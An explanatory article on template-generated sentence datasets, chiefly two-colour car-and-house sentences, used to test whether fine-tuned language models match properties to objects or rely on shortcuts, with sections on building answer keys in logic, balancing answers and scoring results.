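# Template-Generated Datasets for Testing Generalisation in Fine-Tuned Language Models

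## What a template dataset is and what it tests

A template dataset is a collection of artificial sentences that researchers make by filling the gaps in a few fixed sentence patterns. For example, the pattern *There was a [colour] car in front of a [colour] house* can produce the sentence *There was a red car in front of a blue house*, which researchers can pair with the question *Was the car blue?* Because they chose the colours, they know the answer is no, and they can make many more sentences with known answers by choosing other colours. Researchers use these datasets to find out what a language model has learned from training. They train it on some patterns, then test whether it still answers correctly on others.

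A *template* is the pattern with its empty slots, and a *filler* is a word that goes into a slot. The *scene* is the pair of objects, here car and house, and the *construction* is the grammatical form, whatever the objects are. *There was a red ball in front of a blue bat* has a new scene in the old construction, and *The car that was next to the green house was red* has the old scene in a new construction.

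The question about the car tests *predicate-argument structure*, meaning which property belongs to which object. Chaturvedi and Asher (2024), in *Learning Semantic Structure through First-Order-Logic Translation*, use the car sentence as their first example and write its structure as a logical formula:

∃x∃y (Red(x) ∧ Car(x) ∧ Blue(y) ∧ House(y) ∧ InFrontOf(x, y))

The formula means that there are two things, x and y, where x is red and is a car, y is blue and is a house, and x is in front of y. Swapping the two colours changes the formula, even though the sentence contains the same words. Matching properties to objects is a basic skill, but a model that matches them wrongly will make mistakes in any reasoning that starts from the sentence.

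### How a model comes to answer the question

The models learn in two stages. In the first, *pretraining*, a model practises predicting words in a very large body of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that an *encoder model* such as BERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Given *There was a red ___ in front of a blue house*, it learns to favour words like *car*. A *generative model*, the kind behind today's chatbots, uses only the words that came before, so it can also write new text. Neither task explicitly requires the model to identify which of the two objects is red.

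*Fine-tuning* is further training of the finished model on a smaller, targeted dataset. For an encoder model, the researcher inputs the sentence and question together and adjusts the model until it correctly classifies the pair as yes or no. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a few thousand examples are typically enough for a new task. A generative model can also be fine-tuned, or it can answer from a prompt without further training.

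*Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues, 2022) found that OpenAI's generative model text-davinci-003 scored perfectly on the first set of two-colour sentences from a prompt alone. Since a model can already work out the colour of a car, researchers use a template dataset to test something narrower, which is what a particular round of training on particular sentences taught a particular model. Much of this work uses encoder models, which researchers still build. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) released five matched pairs of encoder and generative models, the largest with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), all trained on the same data so that others could compare the two kinds fairly.

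### What a right answer can show

Suppose a researcher fills in the car template using ten colours, which yields 90 sentences with two different colours each. The researcher shuffles the sentences, fine-tunes a model on 72 of them (the *training set*) and asks it about the other 18 (the *test set*). The model gets every question right. What has it learned?

The model can't have stored the 18 test sentences, because they weren't in its training data. But it may have stored an almost equally simple pattern, that the fourth word in this template is always the colour of the car. *Memorisation* is answering from stored examples or their surface pattern. *Generalisation* is answering correctly on inputs that differ from the training examples in a stated way, and the kind of difference matters a great deal. This model has generalised to new colour pairs, but we don't know whether it can handle a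 new construction.

A model's behaviour alone often doesn't show whether it has memorised or generalised. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) point out in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* that even a model that reproduces a training sentence word for word may not have memorised it, since the sentence may also follow from regularities the model has learned.

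For decades, researchers required only that test data be different from training data, so they split the data at random. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) describes how scores on GLUE, a popular suite of language tests, rose from between 60 and 70 in 2018 to over 90 within a year. Several studies then found that the same high-scoring models failed on data drawn in other ways. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) uses the usual terms *in-distribution* generalisation, for new examples from the same source as the training set, and *out-of-distribution* generalisation, for examples from a different source. In that study, a hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT performed about equally well in-distribution but varied widely out-of-distribution.

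### The nearest-colour rule

A *shortcut* is a rule that gives the right answers on the training data but is not the rule the researcher wants to test. Chaturvedi and Asher describe one that fits the car sentence well: answer yes if the colour in the question is the colour word closest to the object.

The rule correctly answers all four colour questions about *There was a red car in front of a blue house*. *Red* is one word away from *car* and *blue* is five, so the rule answers yes to *Was the car red?* and no to *Was the car blue?* *Blue* is one word away from *house* and *red* is seven, so it also answers both questions about the house correctly. It uses no information about which object is in front or which words modify which.

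In *The car that was next to the green house was red*, *green* is six words away from *car* and *red* is nine. The rule therefore assigns green to the car and gets both questions about the car wrong. It gets both questions about the house right, because *green* is right next to *house*. The score is two out of four, the same as the average for random guessing, but both errors are about the car.

The nearest-colour rule fails only when a sentence puts the wrong colour closer to an object than the right one. A longer or more complex sentence is therefore not automatically a better test. In *The car that was red was standing in front of a house that was blue*, each colour is in a relative clause, three words from its object, but the rule still gives the correct answer every time.

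Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort the rules a model might adopt by the point at which each one breaks down. Their scheme carries over to the colours:

| Rule | Training sentences | Same template, new colour pairs | *The car that was next to the green house was red* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say yes if the colour appears anywhere in the sentence | Fails | Fails | Fails |
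| Look up the stored answer | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Nearest colour | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Follow the structure of the sentence | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Only the last column separates the nearest-colour rule from the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point with a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes, because it had learned to use position and ignore shape. Both rules fit the training pictures, so the network could not have learned from them which one the experimenters intended.

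Chaturvedi and Asher suggest that a model might follow the nearest-colour rule, which does not show that any model does. But there is recent evidence that trained models follow such rules when the data allow it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) planted a signal that agreed with the right answer throughout training, then broke the link at test time. Models that had learned to write out their working often gave the answer the signal pointed to, so their errors were not random.

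### Earlier datasets of this kind

A test reveals a shortcut only if it includes sentences on which the shortcut fails, and researchers have been writing test sentences to specification for years. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, twenty sets of questions about a simulated world, each meant to check one skill as a software test checks one function. One set asks about the positions of coloured shapes. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017), a preprint that appeared at a conference in 2018, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 artificial commands such as *jump twice*. Each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions, and some combinations are kept out of training. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, whose templates target particular shortcuts, so that a model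 using one would fail on predictable sentences. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) used English sentences generated by rule and left planned gaps in the training set. The two-colour sets date from 2024, when *Computational Linguistics* published the paper by Chaturvedi and colleagues, with its five templates, and Chaturvedi and Asher extended the set to 25.

### Why researchers write the sentences themselves

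One reason to generate sentences about cars and houses from a template, even though ordinary text has plenty of them, is that the person filling the slots already knows what is true of each sentence. Someone who collects sentences from newspapers must pay a reader to work that out and write it down.

An invented language also lets researchers calculate what perfect generalisation would look like, which they can't do for English because no one can count its sentences. Wang and colleagues trained small generative models from scratch on a language whose grammar has six slots, ten words for each slot and two possible orders, which makes two million strings. A model that had learned this grammar, and nothing about which strings were in its training set, would give every string a probability of one in two million. If the training strings get a higher probability than that on average, the excess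 is memorisation. Early in training, the probabilities of the training strings and the held-out strings approached this value together. In the two larger of the three models, the training strings later gained probability while the held-out strings lost it.

Artificial sentences also let the researcher change one thing at a time. The researcher can swap *red* and *blue* without changing any other word, or keep the colours and move one of them to the end of the sentence. If the model's answers then get worse, there are few possible causes. Kim and Linzen say they generate sentences by rule so that they can control exactly what is in the training data and guarantee that it includes constructions that are rare in real text.

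A test question should also not be answerable from what the model already knows. *Was the banana yellow?* is a poor question because a model can get it right without reading the sentence. Cars and houses come in many colours, so general knowledge helps little with questions about their colour. In HANS, McCoy and colleagues similarly avoided pairs like *The student read the book* and *The book read the student*, where plausibility alone is enough to find the answer.

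*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) shows how much familiarity can inflate a score. It compared models on existing tests before and after replacing some of the words with ones absent from pretraining. The scores of pretrained models dropped drastically, while those of models without pretraining, for which all the words were equally new, held steady. The two-colour sentences only partly protect against this inflation, because any pairing of colours is arbitrary but the words *red* and *car* appear countless times in every model's pretraining data.

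Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, fine-tuned models on templates with a made-up verb, such as *The ___ has always blorked the ___*, and tested them on the passive, *The ___ has always been blorked by the ___*. The models ranged from BERT to a generative model with 2.8 billion parameters, small by current standards. In one experiment, only white things could blork and only red things could be blorked, a restriction that matches no English verb. People who learned the verb from active sentences handled the passive about as well as the active, but every model did worse on the passive. The models succeeded only when the nouns suggested a verb they had already learned, as when people blorked beverages and *blork* could mean *drink*.

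### The cost of narrow patterns

This control has drawbacks. *Sorting through the noise* (2021), which tests models on more than 40,000 generated items, treats synthetic sentences as a complement to natural ones and acknowledges that they have limits. The most awkward limit for fine-tuning is that a model can learn the small family of patterns itself.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) give the clearest demonstration in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. They wrote logic puzzles in a bare template language, with facts like *Alice is happy*, rules like *If smart and cautious, sad*, and a query to mark true or false. They first proved that BERT can do the task by working out by hand a set of parameters that solves the puzzles. Then they generated training data in two ways: one method picks the rules at random and computes the answers, and the other picks the answers and then finds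 rules to match. Either method can produce any puzzle in the space. BERT trained on the second kind scored at least 99% on puzzles of that kind, but only 53% on puzzles of the first kind that needed two steps of reasoning. Training on a mixture fixed this, but when the researchers slightly adjusted one of the generators, accuracy on six-step puzzles dropped to about 55%.

That experiment kept the templates fixed and changed the statistics of the puzzles. Some of these statistics are clues to the answer. For instance, the query is more likely to follow from the rules when a puzzle has more of them, so a model can beat chance by counting rules. Zhang and colleagues argue that such clues are too numerous to remove, because they come from logic itself and not from carelessness in building the data. A carefully written template therefore doesn't guarantee a test free of them.

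bAbI ran into trouble of a similar sort. Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2022), in *Dyna-bAbI*, took models that scored above 99% on the original tasks and gave them questions that combined skills the tasks had taught separately, such as keeping track of an object and working out whom *he* refers to. Pretrained models lost 20 to 50% of their accuracy, and the rest lost 50 to 80%.

The first two-colour set had a similar problem. All five of its templates put each colour directly before its object, so the nearest-colour rule answers every question correctly. Chaturvedi and Asher noticed that a model trained on one of the five could also answer questions about the other four. Because the same rule works on all five, this result is not good evidence of generalisation to new templates. They responded by writing new templates, several of which put another object's colour between a noun and its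 own colour.

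## Building the sentences and the answer key

Chaturvedi and colleagues built the first two-colour dataset from five templates, one for each scene:

- *The [colour 1] car was standing in front of a [colour 2] house.*
- *They played with a [colour 1] ball and [colour 2] bat.*
- *The man was wearing a [colour 1] shirt and a [colour 2] jacket.*
- *The house had a [colour 1] window and a [colour 2] door.*
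- *A [colour 1] glass was placed on a [colour 2] table.*

The two colours always differ. Different colour combinations give 130 one-sentence texts, or 26 per template. The dataset must use at least six colours, because five make only 20 ordered pairs. Six or more make at least 30, so the dataset leaves some pairs out.

Each text comes with four yes/no questions, for a total of 520. For *The blue car was standing in front of a red house*, the answer is yes to *Was the car blue?* and *Was the house red?*, and no to *Was the car red?* and *Was the house blue?* Each question also has a reworded version, such as *Was there a red car?* for *Was the car red?*, which brings the total to 1,040. The two wordings are meant to be equivalent, so a model that understands the text should give both the same answer.

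### Five scenes in five constructions

To defeat the nearest-colour rule, Chaturvedi and Asher kept the five scenes and wrote each one in five constructions, which makes 25 templates. They call this set D1,1, because each of the two objects has one property. The table shows the constructions for a red car and a blue house. The last two columns show whether the car would get the right colour under the nearest-colour rule and under a rule that matches colours to objects in the order they appear.

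| Construction | Sentence | Nearest colour | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | *The red car was standing in front of a blue house* | Right | Right |
| Relative clauses | *The car that was red was standing in front of a house that was blue* | Right | Right |
| Contrast | *Blue was not the colour of the car but of the house* | Wrong | Wrong |
| Colour first | *Red was the colour of the car in front of the blue house* | Wrong | Right |
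| Colour last | *The car that was in front of the blue house was red* | Wrong | Wrong |

The contrast template has only one colour slot, so it rules out blue for the car without telling us what colour the car was.

The constructions vary a little from scene to scene. The relative-clause sentence about the ball is *The ball that they played with was red and the bat was blue*, where the colours are outside the relative clause. In *Red was the colour of the ball that was hit by the blue bat*, both colours are six words away from *ball*, so the nearest-colour rule gives a tie, whereas it gave a wrong answer for the car. Someone comparing scores between scenes is therefore also comparing slightly different sentences.

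### More properties for each object

Chaturvedi and Asher wanted to test two difficulties. One is the distance between an object and its colour, and the other is a noun with several adjectives, as in *an old green dirty car*. A reader applies each adjective to the same car, however many there are. A model that instead learned one pattern for a single adjective and another for two would need to see most of the possible combinations in training.

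To test this, they added adjectives to the five original templates and made the sets D2,1, D2,2, D3,1, D3,2 and D3,3. The two numbers in each name are how many properties each object has, in either order. For example, *A clean red glass was placed on a modern dirty white table* is in D3,2 because the glass has two properties and the table has three. The sets range from 260 sentences for D2,2 to 2,088 for D3,2.

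A sentence in which the objects have i and j properties contains i + j properties, and the researcher asks about each of them for both objects. That makes 2(i + j) questions per wording:

| Set | Properties in the sentence | Questions per wording |
|---|---|---|
| D1,1 | 2 | 4 |
| D2,1 | 3 | 6 |
| D2,2 | 4 | 8 |
| D3,1 | 4 | 8 |
| D3,2 | 5 | 10 |
| D3,3 | 6 | 12 |

None of these larger sets uses the colour-last construction or any other construction that separates an object from its properties. Chaturvedi and Asher did not combine the two difficulties because they expected that to be too hard for the models they were testing. A good score on D3,3 is therefore no evidence that a model can handle *The car that was in front of the old dirty house was big and red*.

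They also wrote a set of "and" questions about the 25 templates of D1,1, such as *Was there a blue car and a red house?* If the car was red and the house blue, the question contains the right words in the wrong pairs. Both halves are then false, so a model that knows only the colour of the car can answer no. To answer *Was there a red car and a red house?*, it would also need to know the colour of the house.

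### Generating a set step by step

A researcher can generate a set like D1,1 with a short program:

1. Pick a scene, such as car and house.
2. Pick a construction, such as colour last.
3. Pick an ordered pair of different colours, such as red and blue. Blue and red count as another pair.
4. Fill the slots to get *The car that was in front of the blue house was red*.
5. Fill the same slots in a logical formula that the researcher has written for this template.
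6. Cross every colour with every object, which gives four questions: car and red, car and blue, house and red, house and blue.
7. Look up each combination in the formula and label the question yes or no.

With six colours there are 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs. Each pair goes into each of the 25 templates, which makes 750 sentences and 3,000 questions, or 6,000 with the reworded copies.

Some of those 750 sentences are identical. The contrast template uses only one of the two colours, so its 30 pairs produce just six different sentences. Each scene then has 4 × 30 + 6 = 126 distinct sentences, and the whole set has 630. A random split can put one copy of a sentence in the training set and another in the test set, where a model could answer from memory. Chaturvedi and Asher seem to have removed the duplicates from their dataset. In one experiment they trained on the window and door and tested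 on the other four scenes, with 440 test sentences. This matches the total for the 26 colour pairs of the first dataset with six distinct contrast sentences, which give 4 × 26 + 6 = 110 sentences per scene.

### The logical answer key

The formula for the red car and the blue house uses *first-order logic*, a notation for statements about things, their properties and the relations between them. In Red(x) ∧ Car(x), x stands for a thing and ∧ means "and", so x is both red and a car. ∃x means "there is at least one thing x such that", and ¬, which appears in the contrast formulas, means "not".

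The formula is the same for the adjectives and for the colour-last construction, apart from the exact name of the relation. It is useful as an answer key because it records which colour belongs to which object, regardless of word order. Red has the same letter as the car, and blue has the same letter as the house.

The researcher answers each question by checking what follows from the formula. Chaturvedi and colleagues use the standard definition of *logical consequence*, in which a statement follows from a text if the statement is true in every possible situation where the text is true. The answer to *Was there a red car?* is yes if ∃x (Car(x) ∧ Red(x)) follows from the formula. It does, because every situation that fits the sentence contains a red car.

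The "no" answers are harder to justify. The formula allows x to be both red and blue, so the researcher has to assume that nothing is both. That is enough to answer *Was the car blue?*, which is about the car in the sentence, but not *Was there a blue car?*, because there could be a second, blue car that the sentence doesn't mention. For that question, the researcher also has to assume that the text mentions everything there is. Logicians call this the *closed-world assumption*, under which whatever the text doesn't establish counts as false.

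Chaturvedi and colleagues asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 a set of 26 questions of the form *Was there a [colour 2] car?* It answered "no" to 12 and "not necessarily" to 14. They took the mixture as a sign of instability, and the answers are inconsistent, since the questions differ only in their colours. But the two answers are equivalent only under the closed-world assumption, and without it "not necessarily" is correct.

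The assumption matters more when the properties include more than colour. For example, if a sentence mentions the clean red glass on the modern dirty white table, we can't tell whether the glass is also modern, since a glass can be clean, red and modern at once. The answer key lists "no" only because the formula doesn't attach *modern* to the glass.

The same choice is explicit in other datasets. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, generated small sets of facts and rules in logic, had a program work out everything that followed, and then used templates to turn the facts and rules into English. In one of their examples, Charlie is both blue and green, so being green doesn't rule out being blue. Dave is green and rough. The answer key marks *Dave is blue* as false because no fact or rule makes him blue, although a careful reader might call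 it unknown.

Johnson, Li and colleagues (2016) avoided the difficulty in *CLEVR* by generating each picture of simple shapes from a complete list of its objects, with the position, size, colour, material and shape of each. Each question has a small program that works out the answer from this list. For *How many red things are there?*, the program picks out the red objects and counts them. Because the picture contains nothing beyond the list, an answer of "no" or zero is true. They also threw out questions with no single answer, such as one about "the cube" to the right of a sphere when there are several cubes there. The two-colour sentences avoid this problem by mentioning only one object of each kind.

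Chaturvedi and Asher wrote a formula for each template by hand, so any mistake in a formula recurs in every sentence from that template. Their formula for *The shirt that went with the blue jacket was red* includes the relation between the two garments, but their formula for *Red was the colour of the shirt with the blue jacket* omits it. The omission doesn't affect the yes/no labels, because no colour question asks about a relation. It would matter in their other test, where a model has to write the formula itself.

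The same fact limits what the questions can test. A model could answer all four questions about the car and the house correctly and still represent the house as being in front of the car. The answers determine only the part of the formula about the colours, although Chaturvedi and Asher intended them to determine the whole formula.

### What crossing and balancing remove

The questions pair every colour in a sentence with every object in it, so that a model can't get them all right by looking only at the object. If the only questions were *Was the car red?* about sentences with red cars and *Was the house red?* about sentences with blue houses, a model could get every answer right by saying yes to *car* and no to *house*. In the 20 templates of D1,1 that have two colours, each sentence has two questions with the answer yes and two with the answer no, and each colour and each object gets one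 of each. Checking whether the colour in the question appears in the sentence doesn't help either, because both colours always do.

The contrast sentence is different because it mentions only blue. Asking only about blue keeps the answers balanced, since *Was the house blue?* and *Was the car blue?* give one yes and one no. The correct answer to both questions about red would be no, and a model could answer both correctly by noticing that the word *red* is missing.

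Using ordered pairs of colours also balances the answers to each question. With six colours, a researcher asks *Was the car red?* about ten sentences from each two-colour template. The car is red in five of them and the house is red in the other five, so the wording of the question alone doesn't predict the answer. The 26 pairs in the first dataset keep this balance only if the missing pairs cancel out, for example if both red-blue and blue-red are missing.

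A model that always gives the same answer is easier to spot when the answer key has equal numbers of yes and no answers. Chaturvedi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, on a general question-answering dataset. It then answered no to all 520 questions in the original wording, so it scored exactly 50%. If three quarters of the correct answers had been no, it would have scored 75%.

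Researchers can check for leftover clues by training a model on the questions alone. Johnson and colleagues did this with questions about pictures. Their network scored about 50% on size, 12.5% on colour and 33.3% on shape, as expected from guessing among two sizes, eight colours and three shapes. On the two-colour questions, a model trained this way should score 50% if no clues remain.

Clark and colleagues dealt with another clue, the word *not*. If every statement that the program couldn't prove appeared in its plain form with the label false, a model could learn to favour that label for plain statements. They therefore negated half of these statements and labelled them true.

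The sets with unequal numbers of properties are harder to balance. In D3,1, one object has three of the four properties and the other has one, so the answer is yes to three of the four questions about the first object and one of the four about the second. A model that answers yes to every question about the object with more adjectives, and no to every question about the other, scores 75% without working out any pairings. The same strategy scores 67% on D2,1 and 60% on D3,2. Half the answers in each set are still yes, so counting the yes and no answers won't reveal the problem.

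### What they leave in place

Balancing controls how often each answer occurs, but not where the words appear. In the adjective sentence about the car and the house, the second word is always the car's colour and the tenth is always the house's. All the colours are single words, so every sentence from a template has the same length. In the two-colour templates, length alone can't predict the answer, because each sentence has two yes answers and two no answers, but it can help a model recognise the template and then use the colour in the right position.

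The nearest-colour rule fails on the new templates, but a slightly changed version still works. It gives the object that comes later in the sentence the colour word closest to it, and gives the earlier object the remaining colour. In *The car that was in front of the blue house was red*, the house gets blue and the car gets red. This rule is right on all 20 templates with two colours, and it also correctly denies that the car was blue in the contrast sentence. A perfect score on D1,1 therefore doesn't rule out a rule based on distance either. The rule would fail on a template such as *The car and the house were red and blue respectively*, where the house is blue but *red* is the colour word closer to *house*.

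The sets with more properties allow an even simpler shortcut. All their adjectives come before the noun, so a model can always be right by giving each adjective to the next object in the sentence. The sentences are also longer than the originals. The car sentence has 11 words in D1,1 and 15 in D3,3, so a drop in the score could come from the extra words or the extra properties. The relative-clause sentence in D1,1 also has 15 words, so researchers can use it to separate the two explanations.

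### Objects without a usual colour

The choice of objects also matters, because a model learns associations between objects and colours during pretraining. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked people how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. They sorted the objects into three groups: those with one typical colour, such as carrots, those with a few, such as apples, and those that can be any colour, such as cars and shirts.

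They then compared these judgments with word counts from text and with language models' predictions. People rarely mention what everyone knows, so "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in a large collection of books. The models' predictions were closer to these misleading word counts than to people's judgments.

Larger models have different expectations from smaller ones. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) found that RoBERTa-large, an encoder model, ranked green as the most likely colour for bananas. On objects with one typical colour it was right 43% of the time, while the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM, two much bigger generative models, were right more than 80% of the time when given five examples. A sentence about a green banana would therefore agree with the smaller model's expectation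 and conflict with the larger ones', so differences in their scores would partly reflect the colours each had learned to associate with fruit.

A model's expectations can also override the text. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) includes an example with the same two-slot structure as the colour sentences. The generative model Mistral-7B was given *Li Wei lives in Russia, and Sergey lives in China* and asked who lives in Russia. It answered that neither did, because Li Wei is a Chinese name.

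Expectations about an object's usual colour don't raise the score in a balanced set. A model that always treats bananas as yellow answers *Was the banana yellow?* correctly in the half of cases where the sentence agrees, and incorrectly in the half where something else is yellow. But its errors look like failures to match colours to objects, even though the model may do that perfectly well for cars.

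Researchers can deliberately include objects with a usual colour to measure how a model's expectations affect its answers. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026), which tests models that take images as well as text, uses objects in their usual colour, the same objects in a wrong colour, and shapes with no usual colour. If a model does well on the shapes but badly on the wrongly coloured objects, its expectations are a likely cause. To choose its wrong colours, *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) asked a model what colour each object was and picked from the five least likely answers, avoiding swaps between similar colours such as red and orange. Avoiding similar colours would help with text too, since the answer key depends on nothing being two colours at once.

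A template can also leave out objects that have colours of their own. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) uses *[name] likes the color [colour]*, where the model must still match each colour to a person.

The objects in the two-colour sets are mostly reasonable choices. Cars and shirts are in Paik and colleagues' any-colour group. A list of typical colours on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, gives white for a house and black for a jacket, but both come in other colours often enough. The window is a stranger choice. Paik and colleagues excluded windows from their study because windows are transparent, yet Chaturvedi and Asher fine-tuned their models on a scene with a window and a door.

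## Scoring the answers

On a balanced set, a model that always answers "no" scores 50%, the same as a model that guesses, so researchers also need to report how often the model answered "no".

With that extra number, we can calculate the model's accuracy on each type of question. Let A be the overall accuracy and s the share of "no" answers. If every answer is either yes or no, the model's accuracy is A + s − 0.5 on questions whose correct answer is no, and A − s + 0.5 on those whose correct answer is yes. The table shows the results for two models on the 520 original questions of the first two-colour set. Chaturvedi and colleagues tested XLNet-large, a pretrained model from the same period as BERT, and Chaturvedi and Asher tested Llama-2-7B, a generative model with seven billion parameters.

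| Model | Accuracy | Share of "no" answers | Right when the answer is no | Right when the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet-large | 75.2% | 74.8% | 100% | 50.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 74.2% | 55.8% | 80.0% | 68.4% |

The accuracies are almost equal, but the models make different errors. All of XLNet-large's errors were "no" answers to questions about the right colour. Llama-2-7B's errors included both wrong "yes" answers and wrong "no" answers.

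Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, turn this into a single score, the *competence floor*, which is the lower of the two accuracies. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and about 50% for one that guesses. They gave 29 models template questions about words like *probably* and *might*, with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible. Only nine had a floor above 50%. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 54.8% overall, slightly better than guessing, but its floor was 9.5% because it said "yes" to nearly everything.

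Other studies have found a bias towards "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models answering in English favour "no" whether it means agreeing or disagreeing. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) found that models tend to say "no" when they lack the knowledge to answer. The second study tested facts that a model has to remember, but if the same thing happens with sentences it has to read, the share of "no" answers will rise as the sentences get harder.

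### All-questions accuracy

*All-questions accuracy* is the share of sentences for which a model answers every question correctly. Chaturvedi and Asher, who call it pred-arg accuracy, introduce it because a model that gets three of the four colour questions right hasn't matched the colours to the objects. A sentence in D1,1 needs four correct answers to count, and a sentence in D3,3 needs twelve.

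A high score is much harder to get by luck on this measure. Guessing succeeds on one sentence in 16 in D1,1 and one in 4,096 in D3,3. A model that always says "no" scores zero. A model that says "yes" only to questions about the object with more adjectives also scores zero, even though it answers 75% of the individual questions in D3,1 correctly.

The drawback is that the score falls as the number of questions rises, even if the model is no worse at answering them. To allow for this, we can compare it with what we would expect if the errors were independent. If a model gets each question right with probability p, it gets all n questions about a sentence right with probability pⁿ. Here are three results from Chaturvedi and Asher's prompting experiments, in which the models had no further training. All three use the original wording, *Was the car red?*

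| Model | Set | Questions per sentence (n) | Accuracy per question (p) | pⁿ | All-questions accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | D1,1 | 4 | 94.1% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Mistral-7B | D3,3 | 12 | 96.1% | 62.0% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | D3,3 | 12 | 80.7% | 7.6% | 24.6% |

Mistral-7B's all-questions accuracy (the last column) is almost 17 points lower on D3,3 than on D1,1 because it has to get twelve answers right instead of four. It answers the individual questions slightly better on D3,3, so the lower score is not evidence that it has trouble with three adjectives in a row.

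Llama-3-8B gets over three times as many sentences entirely right as it would if its errors were independent, because the errors are clumped in some sentences. It makes 12 × 0.193 = 2.3 errors per sentence on average, but about a quarter of the sentences have none, so the rest average 3.1.

Errors can clump when one mistake about a sentence affects several answers. A model that swaps the colours of the car and the house gets all four questions wrong. Errors can also clump because some templates are easier than others. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on one of the five templates in D3,3 and answers 75.9% of questions correctly on the other four templates, with independent errors. If the templates are equally common, it answers 80.7% of individual questions correctly and gets every question right 22.9% of the time, which is close to Llama-3-8B's result. The published averages don't show whether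 this happened, but a separate score for each template would.

A match with pⁿ suggests that errors don't clump much within sentences, but it is weak evidence that they are independent. If Mistral-7B had never made more than one error in the same D1,1 sentence, its all-questions accuracy would have been 1 − 4 × 0.059 = 76.4%, only two points below the figure for independent errors.

All-questions accuracy is most useful when the ordinary score looks good. Averaged over the two wordings, Llama-2-7B answered 63.9% of the questions about D3,1 correctly, clearly better than chance. But it got all eight questions right for only 2.6% of the sentences. The model evidently learned something from the text, but it almost never learned which properties belonged to which object.

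### Scoring a translation into logic

Yes/no questions cover only what the researcher thinks to ask. If a model's reading of the car sentence included a green bicycle, no question about the car or the house would reveal it. Chaturvedi and Asher therefore also fine-tuned generative models to translate each sentence into a logical formula, which they scored in three ways:

- *Exact match* is the share of formulas that are the same as the answer key.
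- *Recovered structure* is the share from which a program can work out the right properties for each object, even if the formula is badly written.
- *Invented content* is the number of formulas that mention things the sentence doesn't.

On D1,1, Mistral-7B scored 48.0% on exact match and 85.7% on recovered structure, with invented content in 12 of 440 formulas.

The gap between the first two scores comes mainly from what Chaturvedi and Asher call glueing. The correct translation of *big, red, shiny car* is Big(x) ∧ Red(x) ∧ Shiny(x) ∧ Car(x), but a model may write BigRedShiny(x) ∧ Car(x). In logic, BigRedShiny is a single name with no connection to Red, so the formula doesn't imply that the car is red. A program can still split the name into its parts. Each object in D1,1 has only one colour, so a glued name there would join the colour to the noun, as in BlueGlass(x).

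Chaturvedi and Asher suspect that the models learned to do this from FOLIO, a dataset of English sentences with logical translations that was also used in training. FOLIO sometimes joins the words of a phrase like *very large* into one predicate. If so, exact match partly measures a notational habit, and recovered structure is the fairer test of whether the model matched properties to objects. But recovered structure is also a generous test, because a model can produce BigRedShiny by copying three adjectives in order, and the program then separates them. The program still cannot restore a property that the model left out, as in Big(x) ∧ Red(x) ∧ Car(x).

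Models can invent strange content. One translated *A clean red glass was placed on a modern dirty white table* into a formula that included a second table with the property DontMindIfImWhite.

The published figures imply that a formula can count as recovered even if it contains invented content. A version of Llama-3-8B with extra training templates had a recovered-structure score of 91.8% on D1,1 and invented content in 62 of 440 formulas (14.1%). These percentages add up to more than 100%, so at least 5.9% of the formulas must be in both groups. A high recovered-structure score therefore doesn't mean that the formulas are safe to reason from, and researchers need to report invented content separately.

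### Why thousands of sentences are not thousands of tests

The 520 original questions in the first two-colour set come from only five templates. A model that correctly answers questions about a red car and a blue house will probably do the same for a green car and a white house, because only the colours have changed. After many questions from the car template, another one adds very little information.

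Statisticians meet the same problem when they study students in groups. Dreyhaupt, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, explain that students in the same seminar tend to get similar results, so 100 students in five seminars provide less information than 100 students who have nothing to do with each other. The correction is called the *design effect*:

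design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of students in each group, or questions from each template. The *intracluster correlation* r measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are all the same. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective number, which is the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

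The first two-colour set has 520 / 5 = 104 questions per template. If r is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 103 × 0.2 = 21.6, and the 520 questions give only as much information as 520 / 21.6, or about 24, independent questions.

The value of 0.2 is only an illustration. With r = 0.05 the effective number would be 85, and with r = 0.5 it would be 10. Dreyhaupt and colleagues warn that a study with few groups can't estimate r reliably, so five templates won't show which value of r is right.

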